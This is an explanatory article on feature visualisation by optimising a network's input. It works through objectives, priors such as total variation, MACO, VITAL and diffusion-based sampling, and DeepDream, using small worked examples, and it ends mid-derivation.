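# Optimising a neural network's input: what different objectives reveal about the network

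## How an input is optimised while the network stays fixed

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output, such as a score for each kind of object the image might contain. Training adjusts the network's weights, a large set of numbers that determine what the function does. After training, a researcher can freeze the weights and instead adjust the input, a little at a time, to raise or lower a number computed from the network's response, called the objective. The resulting image, text or other input is called the optimised input.

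Researchers optimise an input to learn what a part of the network responds to, or how little an image has to change before the network's prediction changes. The objective determines which of these the optimised input reveals, and a network with only two inputs is enough to show why.

### The parts of a network

Each layer of a network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(a) = max(a, 0), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

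A unit is one computed quantity inside the network. It may be a single neuron or a channel, which in an image network means the same filter applied at every position. A unit's activation is its value for a given input.

The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

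p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The network predicts the class with the highest logit. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal, so a small step across it changes the prediction.

The example network has two inputs, two hidden units and two classes, A and B:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

zA = h1, zB = 2·h2

At the input (2, 1) the hidden activations are h1 = 3 and h2 = 1, so zA = 3 and zB = 2. The network predicts A with a probability of 73%.

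### The loop

Training changes a network's weights while the examples stay fixed. The training program measures the error on some examples, then uses backpropagation to find how a small change in each weight would change the error. Backpropagation applies the chain rule backwards through the layers, and the resulting list of rates of change is called the gradient. Continuing the same calculation back to the input gives a gradient for every pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) compares its method for picturing an image classifier's classes to training, except that the method optimises the image and keeps the trained weights fixed.

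The procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose a starting input: random noise, a blank image or a real example.
2. Run the network on it (the forward pass) and record the activations.
3. Compute the objective from them.
4. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the input.
5. Move the input a small step along the gradient to raise the objective, or against it to lower the objective.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the objective no longer improves or the allotted steps run out.

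A survey of the field by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, writes the update for a response a(x) as

x_(t+1) = x_t + ε · ∂a(x_t)/∂x_t

where ε is the step size, which researchers choose by trial. The weights enter the calculation of the gradient but never change.

This optimisation loop predates its use for studying units. *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, a paper from the early years of backpropagation, applied it to a small network that mapped spelling to sound. The method adjusted the input until the network produced a specified output, in an attempt to recover words' spellings from their phonetic forms.

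The first statement of the idea as a way to find out what a unit does came from Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They named it activation maximisation and wrote it as

x* = arg max h_ij(θ, x), over inputs x with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h_ij is the activation of unit i in layer j, θ is the set of fixed weights and biases, and ρ is the required length of the input vector. Without the length condition, the activation of a unit like h1 in the example would keep growing as the input grows, so the problem would have no solution.

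Erhan and colleagues started from random pixel values between 0 and 1. After each step they rescaled the input to the average norm of the examples in the dataset, and they stopped once the activation barely rose. This method can end at a local maximum instead of the best input overall, so they ran it from nine random starts for each unit, on networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12×12 patches of natural images. They were surprised that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. On 20×20 patches, the runs no longer converged to a single solution.

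*Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes optimisation runs that began from the same noise image, with the same settings and fixed random seeds, but still produced somewhat different pictures. It is therefore safer to draw conclusions from several runs than from one.

### Several objectives on one small network

**Raising a class score.** Near (2, 1) both hidden units are active and zA equals x1 + x2, so the gradient of zA is (1, 1). A step to (2.1, 1.1) raises zA from 3 to 3.2 and leaves zB at 2. The weights feeding h1 are also (1, 1). This is an example of Erhan and colleagues' point that the fixed-length input that maximises a first-layer unit is proportional to the unit's filter. If the input's length is held at √5, the length of (2, 1), the loop ends near (1.58, 1.58), where zA is about 3.16.

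**Raising a class probability.** With two classes, the softmax probability of A depends only on the gap between the logits:

zA − zB = (x1 + x2) − 2(x1 − x2) = −x1 + 3·x2

The input now moves along (−1, 3). A step to (1.9, 1.3) again brings zA to 3.2, but it also lowers zB from 2 to 1.2, so the probability of A rises from 73% to 88%. The gap between zA and zB widens by 1.0, and 0.8 of that comes from the fall in zB. At (1.75, 1.75), h2 reaches zero and zB can't fall any further, so the gradient becomes (1, 1).

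Simonyan and colleagues optimised the class score for this reason. When they tried the probability instead, the images were visually weaker. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better images from logits, but they mention another possible explanation, that the softmax may be harder to optimise through. In the example network, the suppression of B follows directly from the arithmetic, but it is less clear how much of the trouble with real classifiers this suppression explains.

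The two logits are equal on the boundary, the line x1 = 3·x2. The nearest point on it to (2, 1) is (2.1, 0.7), about 0.32 away, where both logits are 2.8. Moving there changes the input by (0.1, −0.3), which is exactly opposite to the direction that raises the probability of A fastest.

Moving an input slightly past the decision boundary changes the network's prediction. If the new prediction is wrong and the change to the input is small, often too small for a person to notice, the altered input is an adversarial example. Nguyen and colleagues note that activation maximisation easily produces adversarial examples when it starts from a real image, such as a barely altered picture of a school bus that the network labels "ostrich".

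**Matching an activation.** In this example, the reference input is (2, 1), and only its first hidden activation, h1 = 3, is known. The optimisation starts from (0, 1), where h1 = 1, and lowers the squared difference (h1 − 3)². The input moves in the direction (1, 1) and stops at (1, 2), which matches the activation but not the reference input. Every point on the line x1 + x2 = 3 also gives h1 = 3, because h1 depends only on the sum of the two inputs.

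This is inversion in miniature. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, applied it to image networks by minimising

‖Φ(x) − Φ0‖² + λR(x)

where Φ(x) is the set of activations at the chosen layer, Φ0 is the set for the reference image, and λR(x) is a weighted penalty on unnatural images. They deliberately looked for several reconstructions of each image, since the differences among reconstructions with nearly the same activations reveal what the layer ignores. The objective remains in use. *Hypersolid* (2026) inverts the embedding of an image, meaning the list of numbers with which a network summarises it, by optimising pixels until the angle between the two embeddings is small.

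A poor match can result from the optimiser getting stuck, even when the network has kept all the information needed to recover the reference. Suppose the objective in the example were to match both h1 = 3 and h2 = 1. The only exact solution is then (2, 1), but the loop from (0, 1) still ends at (1, 2). Along that path, h2 is zero and stays zero under any small change to the input, so the h2 target contributes nothing to the gradient.

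**Making two models disagree.** A second network is identical to the first except that zB = h2. Both predict A at (2, 1). A's lead over B is −x1 + 3·x2 in the first network and 2·x2 in the second. The second lead minus the first is x1 − x2, and increasing this difference by gradient ascent moves the input along (1, −1). At (2.5, 0.5), the first network has logits of 3 for A and 4 for B, so it predicts B, while the second has logits of 3 and 2 and still predicts A.

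In its review of earlier work, *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) treats maximisation, inversion and small perturbations that change the output as closely related ways of exploring what a network has learned. The table also includes disagreement between models.

| Objective | Quantity that changes | Move in the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
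| Maximise | A unit, direction, layer or class score goes up | From (2, 1) along (1, 1) for zA, or along (−1, 3) for the probability of A | What does this part of the network respond to? |
| Match | The distance to a reference input's activations goes down | From (0, 1) to (1, 2) | What does this layer keep, and what does it discard? |
| Cross a boundary | The change needed to alter the prediction goes down | From (2, 1) to (2.1, 0.7) | How close is this input to a different decision, and which change gets it there? |
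| Make models disagree | The gap between two models' outputs goes up | From (2, 1) along (1, −1) | Where do two models part ways? |

A "direction" in the first row is a weighted combination of units in a layer, treated as one feature. The target can also be a feature found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate model that represents a layer's activations using a few active features out of many. *SALVE* (2025) runs the optimisation loop on these features, called SAE latents, starting from random noise.

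### Why not search a dataset?

A simpler way to find inputs that strongly activate a unit is to run the network on a large collection of real inputs and keep the ones with the highest activations. Erhan and colleagues considered this first and saw several difficulties. Someone has to decide how many examples to keep and work out what they have in common, and only part of each example may have produced the activation. Nguyen and colleagues give the case of a unit that fires on a photograph of a bird on a branch, where the photograph alone doesn't show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch.

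Suppose that every input to the example network included a third number, x3, that always rises with x1 + x2 in the dataset but isn't connected to any unit. The examples with the highest h1 would all have a large x3, so a person looking through them could reasonably conclude that h1 detects x3. But the gradient of h1 with respect to x3 is zero, so optimisation leaves x3 at its starting value. Olah and colleagues' main argument for optimisation is that it separates the causes of an activation from things that only correlate with those causes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on reverse-engineering networks, likewise attributes many of the faults of top-activating examples to the fact that they provide only correlational evidence.

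Sometimes a network learns to rely on things that often appear alongside an object. When *Human-aligned Deep Learning* maximised the class "llama" in an image classifier, the pictures filled with the diamond-shaped metal fences that often appear in photographs of llamas. These images are evidence that the fence pattern itself raises the llama score. A dataset search would also have found the fences, but it could not have shown whether they affected the score.

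The top examples also depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked up the top sentences for single neurons in BERT, a language model, across four collections of text. For one neuron, the top sentences from Quora were all questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia were statements of dated events, and those from novels showed characters handling documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie. Annotators found a pattern in the top sentences for 80% of the neurons they examined, so the pattern from any one collection would have looked convincing. But across all four collections, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns. Optimisation from noise needs no collection of examples, although this experiment did not test whether its results would have been more consistent.

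Optimisation can also produce inputs that go beyond anything in a dataset. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) used a model that predicts brain responses, and optimised a visual stimulus to maximise the predicted activity of the fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces. The predicted activity was about four times as high for the optimised stimulus as for a portrait photograph. The paper cautions against concluding that the model treats the stimulus as a face in any everyday sense.

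Dataset search finds varied examples at every level of activation, whereas optimisation usually produces one extreme case, and some studies suggest that natural examples are a better guide to what a unit does. The two methods can also be used to check each other. *Probing the Probes* (2025) used both on concept activation vectors, which are directions that represent a human concept such as "boat" or "horse", and the optimised images agreed with the patterns in the real examples. Getting images that clear required random rotations, rescalings and crops during optimisation, because maximising the similarity alone often produces fine-grained noise.

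## Keeping the optimised input close to real data

An objective that measures only a unit's activation doesn't constrain what the optimised input looks like. For an image classifier, optimisation that starts from random noise with this objective alone usually produces another kind of noise. Nguyen and colleagues give an example made for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early image classifier. The image activates the unit strongly and the network labels it a bell pepper, but a person can't recognise anything in it.

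Researchers add a prior, which is any constraint, penalty or generative model that keeps the input close to real data. A stronger prior gives more realistic images but makes it harder to tell which details the network responds to and which come from the prior.

### Why unconstrained optimisation produces noise

Any image is a sum of waves of brightness and colour. Low-frequency waves change gradually across the picture, while high-frequency waves alternate from one pixel to the next. Photographs consist mainly of low frequencies, but images optimised without constraints contain far more of the high frequencies than photographs do.

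Some of this comes from the gradient itself. Image networks shrink the image as they process it. Strided convolutions skip positions as they move a filter across the image, and pooling layers replace each small block of values with its maximum or average.

Suppose a filter three pixels wide moves along a row two pixels at a time. It covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each fall under two filter positions, while pixel 4 falls under only one. If the filter's weights are equal and every output counts equally towards the objective, the gradient at pixels 3 and 5 is twice the gradient at pixel 4. Each step of the loop then adds stripes one pixel wide, although the filter doesn't detect stripes. In two dimensions the stripes become a checkerboard. Max pooling has a similar effect, because only the largest value in a block influences the output and the gradient for the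 others is zero.

*Feature Visualization* treats these layers as an important part of the explanation, but adds that nobody fully understands why the patterns form. Training probably contributes too, because a classifier learns from photographs, and nothing in its training keeps its response low for patterns that photographs never contain. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) connects the noise to the sensitivity that makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, and adversarially trained networks do show less of this noise.

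The gradient can't be the only cause of unrecognisable images, because a search that uses no gradients also finds them. In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune published "fooling images" that resembled no object, although networks assigned them to ordinary categories with near certainty. They made some of these images with genetic programming, which builds a picture through a sequence of editing operations. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, point out that the network had no "background" class for rejecting such a picture. The softmax has to divide all the probability among the network's classes, so a high probability for "bell pepper" means only that the other classes scored much lower.

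### Penalties, blurring and random transformations

The mildest priors subtract a penalty from the objective:

x* = arg max [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here a(x) is the activation, and λR(x) is a weighted penalty on unnatural images, as in inversion. One common R grows with the size of the pixel values, so it limits how large they become, as Erhan and colleagues' fixed input length does. This penalty does little to reduce noise of moderate contrast.

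Total variation targets the noise directly by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Apart from a constant that rescales it, the version used by Mahendran and Vedaldi is

R(x) = Σ [(x_(i,j+1) − x_(i,j))² + (x_(i+1,j) − x_(i,j))²]^(r/2)

where x_(i,j) is the pixel in row i and column j. A row with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 has four jumps of size 1, so its penalty is 4. A row with a single jump from 0 to 1 has a penalty of 1.

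The exponent r determines how strongly the penalty favours gradual changes over sharp ones. With r = 1, a single jump from 0 to 1 adds the same penalty as four steps of 0.25. With r = 2, the jump still adds 1 but the four steps add only 0.25 in total, so the optimisation spreads changes out and the image becomes blurrier. Mahendran and Vedaldi nevertheless chose r = 2, because r = 1 left isolated spikes in their images. In two dimensions, the penalty for a sharp change depends on the length of its outline, and a tiny spike has such a short outline that it adds little.

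Researchers can also blur the image a little at every step:

x_(t+1) = blur(x_t) + ε · ∂a(x_t)/∂x_t

Applying a blur filter in each update has much the same effect as a penalty that rises with frequency. The update doesn't need the filter's gradient, so it can use any image filter. A bilateral filter, for example, smooths flat areas but keeps strong edges.

Both techniques suppress real detail along with the noise. Total variation depends only on the differences between pixels, so a zebra's stripes raise it just as static does. If a unit responds to fine stripes, a heavy penalty can produce a smooth image without them.

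**Random transformations.** The program shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each update, so over many steps it maximises the average activation across these versions. This discourages patterns that depend on exact pixel positions. For example, if an image contains stripes one pixel wide, a shift by one pixel swaps light and dark, so the gradients that would strengthen the stripes tend to cancel. According to Mahendran and Vedaldi, random shifts, known as jitter, also compensate for the heavy downsampling in a network's early layers. When they visualised the "tree frog" unit of AlexNet, another early classifier, jitter produced larger and crisper shapes.

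*Feature Visualization* uses small random transformations. Each step pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, scales it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding. Most of the article's images took 2,560 such steps. Averaging over these transformations lowers the objective value of any pattern that activates the unit only at an exact position, size or angle, so a unit that responds only to such patterns will look more tolerant than it is.

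These older techniques are still in use. *SALVE* combined random transformations with penalties on total variation and large pixel values to visualise its SAE latents.

All of them work on small neighbourhoods, and none ensures that the picture makes sense as a whole. An image optimised for "bell pepper" may contain pieces of several peppers scattered across the frame. Nguyen and colleagues consider two explanations. The network may have learned only local clues, such as shiny green skin, and not the shape of a pepper. Or it may have learned the shape, but the optimisation can add another patch of skin more easily than it can coordinate thousands of pixels into one object. We can't tell from the picture alone which explanation is right.

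### Optimising frequencies instead of pixels

*Feature Visualization* also changed the loop to adjust the strength of each frequency instead of pixel values, scaled so that all frequencies have equal energy in typical images. Because the red, green and blue values of a photograph tend to rise and fall together, it measured their correlation in the training set and replaced them with three uncorrelated colour coordinates. In optimisation, a change of coordinates like this is called preconditioning.

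Preconditioning changes the route of the optimisation but leaves the optimum where it was, as an image of two pixels shows. Let a be the average-like, low-frequency part and b the difference between the pixels, the high-frequency part:

a = (x1 + x2)/√2, b = (x1 − x2)/√2

Suppose the objective is −(a − 1)² − (b − 1)², which is highest at a = b = 1. Starting from a = b = 0 with a step size of 0.1, ten ordinary gradient ascent steps bring both a and b to about 0.89.

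Now suppose the loop adjusts v, where b = 0.1·v, instead of adjusting b directly. By the chain rule, the gradient for v is 0.1 times the gradient for b, and any change in v changes b by only a tenth as much, so the high-frequency part moves 100 times more slowly. After ten steps, a is again 0.89, but b is only 0.02, so the image looks smooth. After 2,000 steps, b reaches 0.98. The gradient for v is zero exactly where the gradient for b is zero, so both versions have the same maximum.

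Real objectives have many local maxima, and different routes can lead to different ones. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether its preconditioning only speeds up the search or also acts as a prior by changing which maximum it reaches. The images kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests the optimisation had not finished. But preconditioning reduced the noise even with every other prior switched off. If the smoothness comes partly from stopping early, as in the two-pixel example, the number of steps is also a kind of prior.

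### Fixing the frequency spectrum with MACO

Preconditioning slows the growth of high frequencies but doesn't prevent it, and in deeper networks they still appear. Fel and colleagues used the Fourier method to make ten images for each of 1,000 classes in a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a set of patches. On average, the images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs did. They didn't see this excess in the older networks LeNet and VGG. Adding more random transformations didn't make the method work on modern networks.

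Their alternative, MACO, makes the natural spectrum a fixed condition. Each frequency in an image has a magnitude r, which is the strength of the wave, and a phase φ, which determines where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a collection of photographs and optimises only the phases:

φ* = arg max E_τ [a(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ))))]

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns the waves back into pixels, and E_τ is the average over random transformations τ. MACO optimises the phase because, in experiments, people's recognition of objects depended much more on phase than on magnitude. It needs no penalty weight and only two transformations, random crops and added noise.

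Fel and colleagues tested the images on six other classifiers, and all six recognised MACO's images more often than those of the Fourier method. VGG16, for instance, recognised 90% of the MACO images made for a ResNetV2 network, against 20% of the Fourier images. They also tested 174 people, who saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and had to choose the copy that would activate a given output unit more. People who had seen MACO's images of the unit did better than those who had seen Fourier images. The Fourier group did not do significantly better than people who had seen no optimised images.

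But images that were more natural activated the network less. On FlexiViT, a variant of the vision transformer, the full method reached a class logit of 5.1. When Fel and colleagues removed the crops, the noise and a mask that hides unimportant regions, the logit rose to 11.7, but the images were further from real photographs on a standard measure of distance (324, up from 211).

A fixed spectrum can also hide a fault. If a classifier has learned to rely on an unusual amount of fine texture, the image can't show that reliance properly, because MACO can rearrange the waves but can't make any of them stronger. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an optimised image may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal such a feature.

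An image with a natural spectrum may still miss what mattered for a prediction. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used MACO to maximise the six neurons that contributed most to a prediction. In a vision transformer, the network gave the resulting image the original class only 11% of the time, compared with 99% when they maximised SAE latents instead. In a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the figures were 92% for neurons and 83% for SAE latents. The prior was the same in all four cases, so the differences must come from the choice of target.

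### Matching the activations of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces maximisation with a matching objective. It optimises an image so that its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images. The references for a class are random photographs of that class, while those for an internal unit are the image patches that activate it most.

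VITAL compares two distributions by sorting a channel's values in each image and penalising the squared differences between values of equal rank. Suppose a channel responds to dogs' eyes and has the values 5, 0, 0, 0 at four positions in a real photograph. An optimised image with the values 0, 0, 5, 0 matches perfectly, since only the position of the eye has changed. An image full of eyes has the values 5, 5, 5, 5, and its mean squared difference from the photograph is 18.75. Maximising the channel's average would favour the image full of eyes, which is one reason older methods tend to fill the picture with repeated fragments.

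Reference images often contain content unrelated to the unit. For example, grass may appear in many photographs that activate a unit for birds' beaks, and plain matching would copy the grass. For internal units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, an estimate of how much it contributes to the target.

VITAL's images were much easier to recognise. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, identified the intended class in 67% of those made for a ResNet-50, compared with 13% of MACO's images and 69% of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, VITAL's images also scored better than those of the other methods, including when participants had to describe an image without knowing its class.

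However, part of this advantage comes from the reference photographs. Activation maximisation can show that fences raise the score for "llama" because it uses no photographs of llamas. VITAL's class images start from photographs in which llamas and fences already appear together, so a fence in the result is weaker evidence that the network uses fences. Relevance scores reduce this problem only to the extent that they are accurate.

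### Generators and diffusion models

A stronger prior is a second network that has learned to produce realistic images. The method that Nguyen and colleagues call DGN-AM uses a generator G, which turns a list of 4,096 numbers, the code h, into an image. The loop adjusts the code and leaves both networks fixed:

h* = arg max [a(G(h)) − R(h)]

The gradient passes back through the network under study to the image, and then through the generator to the code. A small change in the code alters many pixels together, so the image tends to stay coherent. The search can reach only images the generator can produce.

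DGN-AM gave realistic but rather similar images for each unit. A later method, Plug and Play Generative Networks, added variety by drawing samples instead of looking for a single best image. In its general form, each step has three parts:

x_(t+1) = x_t + ε1 · ∂log p(c|x_t)/∂x_t + ε2 · ∂log p(x_t)/∂x_t + noise

The first gradient increases the probability the classifier assigns to class c, and the second increases the probability of the image under the image model. With suitable step sizes, the procedure draws approximate samples from p(x)·p(c|x), the product of an image model and a classifier.

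Diffusion models have since become a common choice of image model. They learn to remove noise from images, and they generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. *DEXTER* (2025) optimises a text prompt for Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that generates images from descriptions, until the resulting image activates the chosen neurons of a classifier. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies activation maximisation to features inside a diffusion model. It starts from an image that the model produced under the influence of the target feature, so some of the content is there before the optimisation begins. Diffusion models also help produce realistic counterfactuals. For text, a penalty on improbable word sequences plays a similar role to an image prior.

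A learned prior can hide the bell pepper problem. A generator trained on photographs draws whole peppers, so a whole pepper in the result doesn't show that the classifier has learned the shape. The classifier may respond only to shiny green skin, and the generator may add the rest because such skin usually comes with a pepper. Fel and colleagues consider it impossible to separate the generator's contribution from the classifier's, and they used no learned image models in their method or their comparison. Görgün and colleagues see diffusion models as a promising route to photorealism, but only if further research can prevent the generator's own biases from affecting the image.

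### Choosing a distribution instead of a single image

The preprint *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tries to define the best balance between activation and realism. It treats the explanation of a feature as a distribution of images, q. This distribution should be as close as possible to p, the distribution of natural images, while keeping the feature's mean activation at or above a threshold m.

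The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log(q(x)/p(x))

It is zero when the two distributions are equal, and it grows as q puts more probability on images that are rare under p. When m is above the natural mean, the closest distribution has a mean of exactly m, since any further increase would only add to the divergence. To find it, add a multiplier β for the mean activation and a multiplier μ for the condition that probabilities sum to 1:

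Σ q(x) · log(q(x)/p(x)) − β[Σ q(x)s(x) − m] − μ[Σ q(x) − 1]

Here s(x) is the activation for image x. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each q(x) is zero:

log(q(x)/p(x)) + 1 − βs(x) − μ = 0

Solving for q(x) gives p(x)·exp(βs(x)) times a constant, and the constant has to make the total 1:

q(x) = p(x) · exp(βs(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ p(x) · exp(βs(x))

The KL divergence is convex in q, so this is the only minimum. Every natural image keeps some probability, weighted by a factor that grows exponentially with its activation. A larger required mean m leads to a larger β. The product p(x)·p(c|x) from the earlier sampling method has the same form, with β = 1 and log p(c|x) as the score.

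Suppose a feature responds to stripes and there are only three kinds of image. At β = 1, the weights before division are 0.90·1 = 0.90, 0.09·e² ≈ 0.67 and 0.01·e⁴ ≈ 0.55. Dividing each weight by their sum, about 2.11, gives the third row of the table.

| | No stripes | Faint stripes | Strong stripes | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation s | 0 | 2 | 4 | |
| Natural probability p | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
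| q at β = 1 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 1.66 |
| q at β = 2 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 3.62 |
| Pure maximisation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Pure maximisation always picks the third kind of image, even if strong stripes appeared in only one photograph out of a billion.

Dataset search corresponds to applying a threshold. If a researcher keeps only images with an activation above 1, the probabilities become 0, 0.90 and 0.10, with a mean activation of 2.2 and a KL divergence of 2.30. The exponential formula reaches the same mean at β ≈ 1.20, with probabilities of 0.29, 0.32 and 0.39 and a divergence of only 1.51. Most of the images a threshold keeps are only just above it, and a small change can suddenly alter the selection. For example, raising the threshold from 1.9 to 2.1 removes every image with faint stripes.

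Penalised optimisation fits the same framework. Maximising s(x) − λR(x) finds the peak of exp(−λR(x))·exp(s(x)), so exp(−λR(x)) replaces the distribution of natural images. If the penalty R is total variation, this replacement gives blank images the highest probability. The peak of a distribution can also be very different from its typical samples. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is 1,000 heads, although nearly all the sequences it produces contain about 600.

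To draw images from q, Zhou and colleagues developed EnergyDPS, which uses a diffusion model as an approximation to p:

1. Start from random noise.
2. Use the diffusion model to estimate the clean image behind the current noisy one.
3. Compute the feature's activation on that estimate, and its gradient with respect to the noisy image.
4. Remove some of the noise, and add the gradient multiplied by β and a step size.
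5. Repeat from step 2 until no noise remains.

They tested it on DINOv3, a recent vision model, using 100 randomly chosen features from a transcoder, a variant of a sparse autoencoder. They compared it with MACO and with DiffExplainer, a method that optimises the prompt of a diffusion model, after tuning all three methods to reach similar activations. They assessed the images with QualiCLIP and NRQM, two automatic measures of image quality, and with ratings from four people and two AI models. The raters saw sets of four images without knowing which method had made them, and scored how clearly each set showed a common idea from 1 to 4.

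| | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 16.51 | 15.34 | 16.20 |
| QualiCLIP | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| NRQM | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Human raters | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

EnergyDPS has the best score in every row that measures quality or clarity, but its lead over DiffExplainer on NRQM is negligible. The preprint's text describes EnergyDPS's NRQM score as comparable to MACO's and higher than DiffExplainer's, which doesn't match the scores it reports.

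The method's inventors also designed and ran this test, with only four human raters. The automatic measures give higher scores to images that look like good photographs, which a diffusion model learns to make. The raters' scores are better evidence, but they measure whether people see a common idea in the images, and that idea could still be wrong. EnergyDPS is also slower than ordinary optimisation and uses more memory. Zhou and colleagues accept that a natural-image prior may miss evidence that matters to the model but doesn't look natural.

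In another experiment, they generated images for one SAE feature while also steering them towards a fixed text description, as judged by CLIP. Across four images, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, while the CLIP score rose from about 4 to 41 and the content changed completely. The feature can't explain differences between images that activate it almost equally, so the added guidance must have produced them. An image prior can add content in the same way, so a high activation doesn't show that all the content comes from the feature. Repeating the optimisation with a different prior is a partial check, because details that appear under only one prior probably came from that prior.

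## Maximising a unit, a direction, a layer or a class

In activation maximisation, the researcher chooses which number to maximise, which can be the activation of a single neuron, the score of a whole class or something in between. *Feature Visualization* showed most of these options side by side for GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

In an image network, a layer's activations form a grid with several channels. Let a[i, j, k] be the activation of channel k at row i and column j, z_c the logit of class c, and v a list of weights, one per channel.

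| Target | Objective | What the optimised image shows |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | a[i, j, k] | A pattern that activates one filter at one position |
| A channel | Σ_(i,j) a[i, j, k] | A pattern that activates the filter anywhere, often repeated across the image |
| A direction | Σ_(i,j) Σ_k v_k · a[i, j, k] | A pattern that activates a weighted combination of channels |
| A layer | Σ_(i,j,k) a[i, j, k]² | An exaggerated version of whatever the layer already detects |
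| A class logit | z_c | Evidence for the class |
| A class probability | exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k) | Whatever separates the class from the other classes |

### One neuron or a whole channel

Only a limited patch of the image, called the receptive field, can affect a neuron at a given position. The gradient is zero for every pixel outside that patch, so those pixels keep their starting values if the loop adjusts pixels directly.

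The channel objective sums a filter's activations over every position, which rewards copying a pattern across the image. A repeated pattern therefore isn't evidence that the channel detects repetition. *Feature Visualization* used this objective for most of its images.

Repetition can raise class scores too. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) maximised the logits for "ladybug", "monarch butterfly" and "pineapple" in four networks. The images for MobileNet, a small convolutional network, often contained several ladybugs or butterflies. Zhu and Cangelosi interpret this as a sign that MobileNet relies on local features. But MobileNet averages its last activations over all positions before it computes the logits, so each extra ladybug can raise the score whether or not the network has learned the shape of the whole insect.

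A vision transformer represents each image patch with a list of numbers, without using filters that slide across the image. Zhu and Cangelosi treated one position in that list as a channel and combined its values over all patches.

### A whole layer: DeepDream

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) introduced the layer objective, later known as DeepDream, in *Inceptionism*. It strengthens whatever a chosen layer detects in a photograph, without the user having to specify a feature in advance.

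This works because the activations are squared. The gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so an activation of 3 contributes three times as much to the image's gradient as an activation of 1 with an equally large gradient. The code notebook *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* implements this in one line, by setting the gradient at the chosen layer equal to the activations. It describes the objective as the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. The square root changes the length of the gradient but not its direction, and the notebook normalises the size of each step anyway.

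Suppose two units respond to separate patterns and have activations of 3 and 1, and each step increases both activations by 10%. After ten steps they are about 7.8 and 2.6, so the gap has grown from 2 to 5.2. In the same way, a cloud that slightly activates bird features becomes more like a bird at each step, which activates those features more strongly at the next.

Mordvintsev and colleagues found that maximising lower layers added strokes and simple ornaments to a photograph, while maximising higher layers added complex shapes or whole objects. Towers and pagodas appeared on horizons, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. Animals appeared in clouds when the network had been trained mostly on pictures of animals.

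A DeepDream image depends on the starting photograph and the training data as well as the layer. It gives a rough idea of how abstract the layer's features are, but it can't show what any single unit responds to, because thousands of units contribute to the sum being maximised. Mordvintsev and colleagues also started from random noise, which removes the influence of the photograph, but the image still shows a mixture of features.

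The notebook adds random shifts and processes the image at several sizes in turn, called octaves, so that patterns can form at different scales. TensorFlow's later DeepDream tutorial maximises the activations themselves instead of their squares. This gives every activation the same weight regardless of its strength, so the feedback is weaker.

### Class logits and probabilities

Maximising a class can produce images that contain other things besides the object, such as the fences in the llama images. When Mordvintsev and colleagues maximised "dumbbell", every picture included a muscular arm holding the weight. They suggest that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without an arm.

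The standard explanation for why logits gave better images in 2017 is that, as in the small example network, a probability also rises when the other logits fall. The formula for the logarithm of the probability makes this clearer:

log p(c) = z_c − log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Its gradient with respect to the input is

∇log p(c) = (1 − p(c))·∇z_c − Σ_(k≠c) p(k)·∇z_k

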